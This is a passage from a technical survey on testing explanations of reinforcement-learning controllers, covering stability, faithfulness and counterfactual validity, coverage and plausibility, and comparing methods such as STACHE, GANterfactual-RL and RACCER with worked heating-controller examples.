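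Other recent work on noisy controllers mostly measures performance. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proves that its feature scores are stable under bounded changes to the state, but its experiments with noise measure the controller's performance, not how much the scores change.

Attacks that use explanations can provide evidence that the explanations are faithful, but not that they are stable. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes work from 2020 in which attackers used saliency to choose which features to alter in the inputs to a team of agents. If such an attack works better than altering random features, this suggests that the saliency scores are faithful.

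### When stability conflicts with faithfulness

Simply minimising sensitivity leads to a constant explanation, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns, and a constant explanation is wrong in most states. The conflict isn't inevitable, however. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by how badly the scores predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi(s) - (f(s) - f(s-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

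They call this infidelity. They then smoothed several explanations with SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the explanations became steadier and more faithful.

The same thing happens in the heating controller at $d = 0.49$. The plain gradient predicts that changing the forecast has no effect, but raising it by 0.1 increases the margin by 0.36. For changes of 0.1 in either direction, smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduces the infidelity from 0.065 to 0.032.

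More smoothing makes the explanation even steadier, but less accurate elsewhere. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's ratio can't exceed the length of the steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table compares this limit with the actual ratio between $d = 0.49$ and $0.51$, and gives the scores at $d = 0.3$, where a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the margin.

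| Noise $\sigma$ | Ratio | Limit | Room's score at $d = 0.3$ | Forecast's score at $d = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | None | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 21 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.14 | 1.72 |

With $\sigma = 1$, the explanation is very stable but ranks the forecast above the room, because it averages over many states in which the forecast is much colder.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found a milder version of this conflict with its smoothing method, which approximates the median score over noisy copies. Smoothing slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on ordinary insertion and deletion tests, but greatly increased it on versions with added noise. This gain held even when the test noise differed from the smoothing noise. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) suggests choosing the balance explicitly by optimising explanations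 for a weighted mix of faithfulness, stability and simplicity.

Explanations meant to show how to change a decision sometimes cannot also be stable. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution can both change smoothly with the input and always point towards a change that gives the desired result.

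Suppose a ventilation controller switches on when the room is at least 1 degree above or below its target, and the temperature can change by at most 1.2 degrees. If the room is 0.5 degrees too cold, only further cooling can switch the ventilation on, so the attribution must be negative. If it is 0.5 degrees too warm, only further warming can, so the attribution must be positive. A smooth attribution must therefore be zero at some temperature in between. That temperature must be within 0.2 degrees of the target, because farther away only one direction of change can switch the ventilation on. But within 0.2 degrees, both warming and cooling can switch it on, so a score of zero is wrong.

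The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, but Fokkema and colleagues show that the problem arises even for simple quadratic functions, and they expect it in most non-trivial models. They would rather give up smoothness than usefulness, and suggest that an explanation could list all the directions that work instead of picking one.

### Why demand stability anyway

If the policy is unstable, a faithful explanation has to be unstable too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this for debugging, where an engineer wants an exact account of what affected the output. They argue that someone who wants to understand the controller and the system it runs needs the influences that hold across nearby inputs. They add that these explanations may have to be more stable than the model. An explanation that applies only to one exact reading also can't help anyone predict what the controller will do on the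 next one.

This argument is convincing if "nearby" means within the error of the sensors. Raising the forecast by 0.1 increases the heating controller's margin by 0.36 from $d = 0.49$ and by 0.40 from $d = 0.51$, so an engineer whose forecasts are accurate to 0.1 degrees doesn't need to know that the gradient jumps. The explanation "The cold room and the cold forecast are each enough to keep the heating on" is true in both states, is more informative than either gradient, and needs no smoothing.

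An unstable explanation can also serve as a warning. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a filter called REX to withhold a classifier's output when the explanation is unfaithful, unstable or implausible to people. Given one good and one bad explanation, REX rated the good one higher in 67% to 99% of cases across five datasets, and did better than filters based on the classifier's confidence. Some of this success was to be expected, because REX received the same faithfulness and stability scores that helped define a bad explanation. "Stability" here means how much explanations of the same prediction can differ, so REX may reject some explanations that only needed more samples. REX withholds the prediction along with the explanation, but a heating controller must act every hour, so it could withhold only the explanation or hand the decision to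 a simpler backup rule.

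## Whether the predicted smallest change flips the action

With the heating controller at $e = 1$, $d = 0.49$ and $p = 1$, the gradient is 2 for the room, 0 for the forecast and −1 for the price. An engineer using this gradient to find what would stop the heating would conclude that $e$ has to fall by 0.5. A single query to the policy at $e = 0.49$ refutes this prediction, because the heating stays on. The margin there depends on the forecast instead of the room, and equals 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96.

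### Validity and coverage

Suppose a tester asks a method to explain $n$ decisions. It returns a counterfactual state for $r$ of them, and in $v$ of those states the policy does choose the other action. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{r}{n} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{v}{r}$$

If a method returns a state for each of 100 decisions and 60 of the states flip the action, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 60%. A second method runs the same search but checks each state against the policy and discards the 40 that don't flip the action. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%, though both methods explain the same 60 decisions. Any method that discards its failures has a validity of 100% by construction, so only its coverage shows how well it works.

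Discarding failures is good practice because a false counterfactual helps nobody. The product $v/n$ is fairer for comparing methods, and here it is 60% for both methods. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), which concerns classifiers, defines validity as the share of individuals whose counterfactual achieves the desired outcome. This equals the product if people who get no counterfactual count as failures. Afifi's replay of the routing decisions also gives figures of this kind.

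The newest comparison of explanation methods for reinforcement learning reports coverage but not validity. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested four methods on a simulated controller that moves rental bikes between five stations. They explained 100 of the 306 states the controller encountered, those where the best and worst actions differed most. They define coverage as the share of decisions for which a method "successfully generated" an explanation, and it was 99% for every method.

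A result of 99% would be excellent for a method that checks each candidate on the policy. The tree-search version of RACCER, one of the four, does this by filtering out states that don't lead to the target action. GANterfactual-RL, another of the four, uses a trained network that produces some output for any input, so its 99% could mean either that nearly every state flipped the action or that the network nearly always returned something usable.

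### Any other action, or a named one

A counterfactual can answer "why this action?" or "why not that one?", and Gajcin and Dusparic define validity for both questions. If the user names no alternative, the counterfactual $s'$ is valid when the policy's action changes at all, $\pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$. If the user names an alternative $a'$, the policy must choose $a'$, so $\pi(s') = a'$.

The definitions agree with two actions but can differ with three. Suppose the heating controller has three settings: full power when the margin is above 0.5, half power when it is above 0 but no higher than 0.5, and off otherwise. At the example state ($e = 1$, $d = 0.5$, $p = 1$) the margin is 1, so the controller heats at full power. A price rise of 0.5 changes the action, but only to half power. If someone asks why the heating isn't off, the relevant change is a rise of 1, which would turn it off.

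As the number of actions available to a controller grows, the first test becomes easier to pass and the second becomes harder. The bike controller chooses a source, a destination and a number of bikes, which gives roughly 250 combinations. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic accepted any change of action, so a state in which the controller moved nine bikes instead of eight along the same route would count as a counterfactual.

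### Random and continuous actions

A stochastic policy chooses each action with some probability, so the tester has to state a threshold $\tau$ and count a counterfactual as valid if $\pi(a' \mid s') \ge \tau$. Suppose the two-action heating controller heats with probability $1/(1 + \exp(-m))$, which is 73% at the example state. Raising the price by 1 reduces the margin $m$ to 0 and the probability of heating to 50%. If $\tau = 0.9$, the price has to rise by 3.2 before staying off counts as the new action. Requiring only that $a'$ become the most probable action is a weaker test, especially when there are many actions.

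The tester also has to read the action probabilities instead of drawing an action from each state. Two actions drawn from the unchanged example state differ 39% of the time, so a method that returned the original state would appear to have 39% validity.

For continuous actions, the tester needs a tolerance $\delta$, and counts a flip if $|\pi(s') - \pi(s)| \ge \delta$. Suppose the controller opens a valve to $50m$ percent. A price rise of 0.02 is a valid counterfactual if $\delta$ is 1 percentage point, but the price must rise by 0.5 if $\delta$ is 25 points. The tolerance should be no smaller than the valve's precision, but it is better to base it on the effect on the house. If changing the valve opening by 5 points changes the room temperature too little for anyone to notice, a tolerance of 5 points is too small.

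*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the actions instead of the state. It searches for the sequence of actions closest to the agent's own that would have led to a better outcome. This can show where the agent went wrong, but not which inputs its decision depended on.

### Which change is the smallest

An extreme enough state would flip the action of almost any policy, so testers also measure the size of the change. Distance is how far the counterfactual state is from the original, and sparsity is how few features differ. A counterfactual is minimal if no other state that flips the action is closer to the original.

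The distance measure determines which state counts as the smallest change. The table gives three changes that each lower the heating controller's margin from 1 to 0, at which the controller stays off.

| Change | Features changed | Summed distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room −0.5, forecast −0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Room −0.38, forecast −0.19, price +0.24 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

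The price change is the sparsest of all possible changes, the change to both temperatures has the smallest summed distance, and the change to all three inputs has the smallest Euclidean distance. Each measure would give an engineer a different but true explanation.

The smallest change also depends on the units. If the controller recorded the price in units twice as large, the same price rise would count as 0.5 and have the smallest summed distance. The usual remedy is to divide each change by the normal spread of that feature. If the spreads are 1 for the room, 0.5 for the forecast and 1 for the price, the price change and the temperature change both equal 1, and so does every mixture of the two. There is then no single nearest counterfactual, and a program that returns only one has chosen it arbitrarily. Gajcin and Dusparic found no agreed way to measure distance even for classifiers, which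 makes published figures hard to compare.

Sparsity is also measured on two opposite scales. The GANterfactual-RL paper reports the share of pixels that stay the same on Atari screens, so higher is better. The bike study reports the share of features that change, so lower is better. In that study, GANterfactual-RL changed 69% of the controller's 38 features on average, or about 26, so many that few people could say which changes mattered. RACCER's tree search changed 31%, or about 12.

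Some of those changes may have no effect on the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant whose nearest counterfactual differs only in relevant features. A slightly more distant counterfactual also changes her gender. Gender has no effect on the model's decision, but she would think it was a cause of the rejection. Testers can find unnecessary changes by restoring each changed feature to its original value, one at a time, and checking whether the action stays flipped. The two temperature changes in the table are both necessary, because restoring either one turns the heating back on.

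The search itself can also produce invalid states. The usual loss comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

$$\lambda\,(f(s') - y')^2 + \mathrm{dist}(s, s')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $\lambda$ weighs the two terms. Suppose an engineer sets the desired margin to 0 and uses the summed distance. Lowering the two temperatures costs 0.75 per unit of margin, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $0.375/\lambda$. That is 0.375 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.0375 for $\lambda = 10$. However large $\lambda$ is, the search stops just short of the boundary and the heating stays on, so every counterfactual it returns is invalid. Aiming for a margin of −0.1 solves this when $\lambda$ is large enough, but the resulting state is then slightly farther away than it needs to be.

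### Searching every nearby state

If the state has only a few features, each with a limited number of values, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by trying states in order of distance until the action changes. STACHE, which Elashkin and Grumberg published in December 2025, works this way. It measures distance by summing the differences in numerical features and adding 1 for each categorical feature, such as colour, that differs. Two states are neighbours if they differ by the smallest possible step.

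The program queries the policy at the original state and then at its neighbours. If the policy chooses the original action in a state, the program adds that state to the "robustness region" and queues its neighbours. If the policy chooses a different action, the program records the state as a counterfactual and doesn't search beyond it. The full version continues until the queue is empty, which maps the whole connected region where the action stays the same. A truncated version stops after the first distance at which it finds a flip.

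On the heating controller with steps of 0.25, the truncated search finds no change within two steps that flips the action. At three steps it finds exactly one, which lowers the room value by two steps and the forecast by one. The search tries at most 63 states to find it.

Every counterfactual that STACHE returns is valid, because the program has already queried the policy in that state. The results always include the nearest counterfactual. On a shortest path from the original state to the nearest flip, every state before the last is closer than the flip, so the policy chooses the original action in all of them. Those states therefore lie in the connected region that STACHE searches, and the search reaches the flip.

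This argument assumes the program can query every state on such a path. If some combinations of features don't exist and the program skips them, it may have to take a detour, and a state it reaches early may not be the nearest. A feature with larger steps causes a similar problem. If the temperatures move in steps of 1 and the price in steps of 5, STACHE's definition counts only states at distance 1 as neighbours, so the search never changes the price.

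The guarantee also covers only a switch to "any other action", not to a particular one. In the heating controller with three settings and steps of 0.05, no single step changes the margin by more than 0.2, while the band for half power is 0.5 wide. A search from a full-power state therefore meets half-power states in every direction and stops there, before reaching a state where the heating is off. To answer "why isn't it off?", the program would have to keep searching through the half-power states.

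Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. A state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of four stops or in the taxi) and the destination, so there are 500 possible states. The table shows the action and the size of the region for two states at different stages of training.

| State | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
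|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi at the passenger's stop | North, 9 states | Pick up, 3 states | Pick up, 3 states |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger | – | North, 1 state | South, 125 states |

They conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that require precision, such as pickups, and grow for navigation. The growth is plausible, since the trained taxi keeps heading south in a quarter of all states, and in many of them it does so wherever the passenger and destination are. The evidence for the shrinkage is weaker. The nine states belong to the region for the untrained policy's decision to drive north into a wall, and the pickup region had three states both halfway through training and at the end.

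The counterfactuals for the pickup mostly make sense. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step makes the trained policy drive instead. But only three of the four possible destinations are in the region, so changing the destination to the fourth also flips the action. The fourth is probably where the passenger is already waiting, a combination that occurs only after an episode has ended. Training did not push the policy towards a sensible action there, yet by STACHE's distance this counterfactual is as close as the others.

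The size of a region is hard to interpret without knowing the task. In a second environment, where an agent walks to a goal on a small grid, the region had 16 states at one position and 2 at another. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle, yet they count the equally small region for the taxi's pickup as a sign of skill. The second decision may be brittle, but an agent that has to turn somewhere will always have a small region just before the turn.

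The main limit is the number of queries. With steps of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the nearest counterfactual for the heating controller is 15 steps away, and the truncated search may have to try 4,991 states instead of 63. Extra features increase the number of queries even more. If the bike controller's 38 features were all numerical, there would be about 76,000 states within three steps and 23 million within five. The full version also has to store every state in the region.

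### Generated pictures for Atari agents

Exact search is infeasible for game screens, where each step would change one pixel by one shade of grey. Researchers have instead trained networks to generate the counterfactual screen. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first such method.

Their encoder compresses the agent's internal representation of a screen into a code that contains as little information as possible about the agent's next action. A generator then learns to redraw the screen from this code and the agent's action probabilities. Given the same code and different probabilities, it draws a similar screen that should suit another action. Invented probabilities can lead to unrealistic screens, so the method gradually adjusts the agent's internal representation until the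 agent's output resembles the desired action, and uses the resulting probabilities.

The generator's training never checks that the agent would choose the desired action on the new screen. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tried to fix this by treating the task as translation between groups of images, much as other programs turn photographs of horses into zebras. They sort recorded screens by the action that the agent chose and train a generator $G$ to translate a screen $s$ from its own group $a$ to the group of a requested action $a'$. One part of the training rewards screens that a second network, the discriminator $D$, can't distinguish from real ones. The other two parts penalise

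$$-\log D(a' \mid G(s, a')) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

The first penalty is high if the discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action, doesn't predict $a'$ for the new screen. The second is high if translating the new screen back doesn't restore the original.

Neither penalty guarantees its intended result. The generator is trained against the discriminator, which only approximates the agent, so a screen that the discriminator assigns to the target action may not make the agent choose that action. The second penalty favors changes that the generator can undo, whatever their size. A generator that mirrored the screen and then mirrored it back would receive no penalty from this term, though the discriminator would probably detect the mirrored screen.

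Huber, Demmler and colleagues compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents, trained with different rewards, and two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained. One of the Space Invaders agents couldn't see the player's laser cannon. A counterfactual counted as valid only if the agent chose the requested action.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Unchanged pixels, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixels, Olson and colleagues |
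|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, fear of ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL is much better on both measures, but 30% to 54% of its screens don't produce the requested action. Both methods return a screen for every request, so their coverage is 100% and multiplying validity by coverage doesn't change it.

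The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six. If the test requests each action other than the agent's original one equally often, a generator that ignored the request but always changed the action would be right 25% of the time in Pac-Man and 20% in Space Invaders. The older method beat this chance rate for only one of the five agents, by 3 percentage points, which suggests that it has little control over which action the agent chooses.

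Validity depended heavily on the training data. Huber, Demmler and colleagues let the agent act randomly 20% of the time to reach more varied states, then removed the screens where it acted randomly, removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens per action. Without these steps, GANterfactual-RL's validity for the blue-ghost agent fell from 59% to 45%. How well the agent is trained may matter too, since *RACCER* (2023) found lower validity for GANterfactual-RL when the agent in a simple grid game was only partly trained.

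The test itself may have caused some of the failures. The agents take the last four frames as input, which shows how objects are moving, but GANterfactual-RL generates only the latest frame. The testers repeated that frame four times to query the agent, so the input showed no motion. A useful control would be to repeat the original frame four times and count how often the agent still chose its original action. If the action often changed, some of the counterfactuals failed or succeeded because of the missing motion.

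The study's distance measure does not help compare the two methods. It averages the change over all pixels and colours, and both methods scored above 0.99 out of 1 for every agent. Most of a game screen is background, so even moving a ghost barely affects the average.

Validity also didn't fully determine what people learned from the images. In a user study, participants tried to identify which object mattered most to each of the three Pac-Man agents. They averaged 0.80 correct out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The older method's images probably helped even though most of them wouldn't have led the agent to take the action written above them. They may have shown people which objects mattered by changing those objects, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues suggest for the agent that couldn't see the cannon. Participants who saw either method's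 images were no better at choosing the right agent for a given goal.

### Changes too small to see

The nearest counterfactual to a picture may look identical to it. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong output. To find either an adversarial example or a counterfactual, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

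Such changes work because a network can add up thousands of tiny effects. Suppose an agent sees 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, its action margin is 0.1, and a small change to any pixel in the right direction lowers the margin by 0.01 times the size of the change. The table compares two changes that flip the action.

| Change | Margin falls by | Pixels changed | Summed distance | Euclidean distance |
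|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shade in 255, every pixel | 0.28 | 7,056 | 27.7 | 0.33 |
| Half the brightness range, one 25-pixel object | 0.125 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The screen with invisible noise is much closer to the original than the screen with the faded object by Euclidean distance, but farther from it by the sum of absolute pixel changes or the number of pixels changed. Wachter and colleagues attribute such invisible changes to the distances used in research on adversarial examples, which favour small changes to many variables over changes to a few.

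Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the distance affects the result but regard the two kinds of example as formally equivalent. In their view, the difference is that people can understand a change in salary but not a change in thousands of pixel values. The heating controller fits this view. If its margin were 0.01, a price rise of 0.01 would flip the action. Although the change is tiny, the engineer would understand it and learn that the decision was nearly a tie and that the price could settle it.

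Freiesleben thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition, because only an adversarial example must be misclassified. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This distinction is clear when every image has a true label, but states usually have no single correct action. A tester could still apply the distinction to imperceptible noise, because the noise doesn't change the game. If the original action was clearly the best, it still is, and an agent that switches has made a mistake.

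Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples also overlap in tabular data with meaningful features. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derived upper bounds on the distance between the methods' solutions and checked these bounds on real data.

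Validity and distance can't filter out such noise, because it scores very well on both. Olson and colleagues therefore warn against judging a counterfactual screen by how probable the new action becomes. *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) also requires that people can see the change and that the result resembles real data. Generating the screen with a network trained on real screens helps with both, but the validity score still doesn't show whether the agent responded to the ghost that moved or to faint noise elsewhere in the picture.

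Olson and colleagues' baseline avoids this doubt by using the most similar real screen on which the agent chose the other action. Such a screen is valid by construction and contains no artificial noise, though it may differ from the original in many irrelevant ways. For generated screens, a tester could copy only the visibly changed objects into the original screen and check whether the agent's action still flips. If it doesn't, the visible change wasn't enough to explain the original flip.

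## Whether the counterfactual can happen

The nearest state, by summed distance, in which the heating controller stays off has $e = 0.5$, $d = 0.25$ and the price still at 1. The controller may never reach this state, because heating alone can't get it there and the weather would have to change too. If an hour of heating warms the room by 0.4 degrees while the forecast fall stays at 0.5, $e$ is down to 0.2 after two hours, but the forecast alone still gives a margin of 1, so the heating stays on.

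Two states can also have similar features but be far apart in time. Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the example of a farmer who asks why a system predicts a poor tomato harvest. Planting beans instead would change only one feature, but the farmer made that choice at the start of the season, whereas watering more is a change the farmer could have made yesterday. Other states are impossible. A chess position without kings differs from a normal one by two pieces, but no game leads to it.

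Gajcin considers a counterfactual state misleading if the agent would never experience it. Elashkin and Grumberg include such states in their search to test how the policy responds to situations that normal episodes may never produce. Including them helps an engineer looking for flaws in the policy, but not someone who wants to know when the heating will next turn off.

### Measuring the path as well as the state

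Plausibility is the share of counterfactual states that obey the rules of the environment. For example, a bike station can't hold more bikes than it has docks. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word to mean how convincing an explanation is, and in Gajcin's thesis it means how likely the agent is to reach the state under its own policy.

Three more measures come from *RACCER*, the 2023 paper that introduced the search method of the same name. They describe the sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that leads from the original state to the counterfactual $s'$. Reachability is the number of actions, $k$, so lower is better. Stochastic uncertainty is the chance that the same actions, taken again from the original state, end somewhere the policy doesn't choose the target action $a'$:

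$$U = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(s') = a'\bigr]$$

The third measure is how likely the policy is to take those actions itself:

$$F = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P\bigl[\pi(s_j) = a_j\bigr]$$

RACCER calls this "fidelity", but "path likelihood" is a clearer name because "fidelity" usually means faithfulness. In RACCER's example, an agent can open a door with a red key or a blue one and prefers the blue one. The statement "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but this agent rarely picks up the red key.

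Path likelihood is hard to interpret for agents that have only Q-values. RACCER converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If heating has a Q-value of −1 and staying off has −1.71, the policy always heats, but softmax gives heating a probability of only 67%. If those values held for five hours, heating throughout would have a path likelihood of only 14%. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise that likelihood above 99% without changing the policy.

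### Searching possible futures

RACCER needs a simulator that it can restart from any state it explains. It builds a tree with that state at the root and an action on each branch. In each round, it walks down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well so far and actions it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, it tries every available action, sampling the possible results if the environment is random. It then scores the new states and passes the scores back up the tree.

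After 300 rounds, RACCER discards every state in which the policy doesn't choose the target action. From the rest, it returns the one with the lowest loss:

$$L = \alpha k + \beta(1 - F) + \gamma U$$

Here $k$ is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. RACCER estimates $U$ from ten simulated runs, so the standard error can be as large as 0.16.

The weights can decide which explanation the user gets. Suppose the forecast fall has a 30% chance of easing to 0.25 within two hours, and the price is certain to rise to 2 in five hours. Heating for two hours then has a 0.3 probability of reaching a state where the heating goes off, and heating for five hours is certain to reach one. If the longest path allowed is five actions, the scaled lengths are 0.4 and 1, and the uncertainties are 0.7 and 0. Without the path likelihood term, weights of 1 give losses of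 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and 1 + 0 = 1, so the search returns the price rise. Halving the weight on uncertainty reduces the first loss to 0.75, and the search returns the milder forecast.

### The comparison with GANterfactual-RL

*RACCER* compares the method with GANterfactual-RL, the network that translates states from one action's group to another's. The tests used two small games. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a 5 × 5 board must line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls block the way and can grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid where ice sometimes keeps it from moving.

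| Measure | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Coverage × validity | 58% | 75.4% | 46% | 80.75% |
| Plausibility | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
| Path length, scaled (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
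| 1 − path likelihood (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic uncertainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER has perfect validity because of its filter, and perfect plausibility because it uses only states that the simulator produced. It still leads by 17 and 35 percentage points when coverage is multiplied by validity.

The last three rows show the quantities that RACCER minimises, so it should score best on them. GANterfactual-RL's scores there are also mostly penalties, because the testers looked for each of its states in a tree of possible futures and assigned the worst score, 1, if they didn't find it. RACCER received no penalty for the questions it couldn't answer. With the same penalty, its path-length score would rise from 0.13 to 0.34 in GridWorld and from 0.15 to 0.31 in Frozen Lake, still far better than GANterfactual-RL's.

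The share of features changed is more informative because RACCER doesn't optimise it. RACCER also does best on this measure, but its averages leave out the questions it couldn't answer, which were probably the harder ones. In addition, GANterfactual-RL was built for images, not short lists of features.

*RACCER* argues that most of its missing counterfactuals don't exist. Of the 123 unanswered questions in GridWorld, 80 concerned an action that a well-trained agent would never take from there, such as moving left when the dragon is at the far right. That leaves 43 failures, or 8.6% of all questions. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 unanswered questions were of this kind, leaving 5 failures out of 400 (1.25%, which the paper misprints as 0.0125%). But the policy might still move left in some state that it never reaches, so these figures show only that RACCER finds most of the reachable counterfactuals.

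A user study tested whether the difference matters to people. Of 153 recruits, 121 passed the attention checks. They saw ten GridWorld states for each of two agents, with counterfactuals from one of the methods, and then predicted each agent's action in ten new states. Accuracy was 76.19% with RACCER and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185). When participants were asked which agent suited a given goal, accuracy was 53.17% with RACCER and 58.62% with GANterfactual-RL, which was not a significant difference and not far from guessing. Participants rated RACCER's explanations higher for usefulness, detail and completeness, but not significantly higher for being actionable, the quality that reachability should improve most.

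The gain in prediction may not come from reachability at all. The study showed only realistic states but mentions no filter for validity, which requires that the agent would take the stated action in the state shown. If GANterfactual-RL's usual error rate in this game held, about four in ten of its examples were invalid, and removing only those might have eliminated the difference in prediction. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the study also doesn't measure how much either method helped.

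### Evolving sequences of actions

The tree search is slow, explores only forwards and returns a single answer that depends on the weights. Gajcin replaces it with an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, which keeps a population of 24 sequences of up to five actions. Over 25 generations, it combines and mutates the sequences, runs them in the simulator and records the states where the policy chooses the target action. It keeps the sequences that no other sequence beats on every objective, giving priority to those that differ most from the rest.

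This removes the need for weights. In the heating example, the two-hour path is shorter but the five-hour path is more certain. Neither is better on both measures, so the algorithm can return both paths.

The algorithm has two versions. RACCER-Advance starts from the current state and searches for what could change the decision in the future. RACCER-Rewind starts five steps earlier and searches for what would have changed it, including different chance events. Both versions average the policy's probabilities along the path instead of multiplying them, which can hide an unlikely step. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.08 but an average of 0.63.

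The thesis tests them on the two small games, a driving simulator with 30 features and a farm simulator with 10. It counts only valid counterfactuals for every method, so validity is always 1.0 and failures lower coverage instead.

| Task | Coverage, GANterfactual-RL | Coverage, Rewind | Coverage, Advance | Certainty ($1 - U$), Advance | Seconds each, Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 69.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 0.59 | 3 |
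| Stochastic GridWorld | 18.2% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Driving | 65.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 497 |
| Farm | 25.7% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 0.28 | 99 |

The tree search took 27 and 44 seconds per counterfactual in the small games and up to an hour in the larger ones, so Gajcin excluded it from the larger games. The certainty scores show that a valid counterfactual can be hard to reproduce. On the farm, repeating the actions that led to one produced the target action only 28% of the time.

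A plausible state may be unreachable in practice. Every state that GANterfactual-RL generated for Frozen Lake obeyed the rules of the game, but a search found a sequence of actions connecting the original state to the generated one in less than 5% of cases. The search was heuristic and covered only short sequences, so longer ones may reach some of the remaining states.

### The bike-sharing test

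Gajcin and colleagues ran the bike-sharing test from the previous section with EARL, a software library they released in August 2026. EARL includes GANterfactual-RL and all three versions of RACCER. Besides coverage, they measured plausibility and speed on the same 100 states, each with 38 features.

| Method | Coverage | Plausibility | Training time | Time per counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
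| GANterfactual-RL | 99% | 82% | 14 to 16 hours | 0.0007 seconds |
| RACCER, tree search | 99% | 100% | None | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 99% | 100% | None | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 99% | 100% | None | 71 seconds |

The paper's table gives the training time as 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours), while its text says "around 16h". Using the lower figure, the network saves time over the tree search only after about 260 explanations, and over RACCER-Advance only after about 1,400. Someone waiting for an answer may care more about the delay on each question than about the total training and explanation time.

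The plausibility test checks only that no station stores or lends more bikes than its capacity, or has a shortage as large as its capacity. A state could pass all three checks and still contain more bikes than the scheme owns, so 82% is probably too high.

EARL's evaluation leaves out path length, path likelihood and stochastic uncertainty as well as validity, so the results can't show whether the counterfactuals are easy to reach.

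Gajcin's thesis does report these measures for an earlier version of the bike task, in which the counterfactual had to produce a named action. Both evolutionary methods found a valid state for every question, but always at the maximum distance of five actions and with a certainty of 0.00. Only 39% of GANterfactual-RL's states were plausible. Gajcin attributes these results to the roughly 250 possible actions, since few states produce any particular one.

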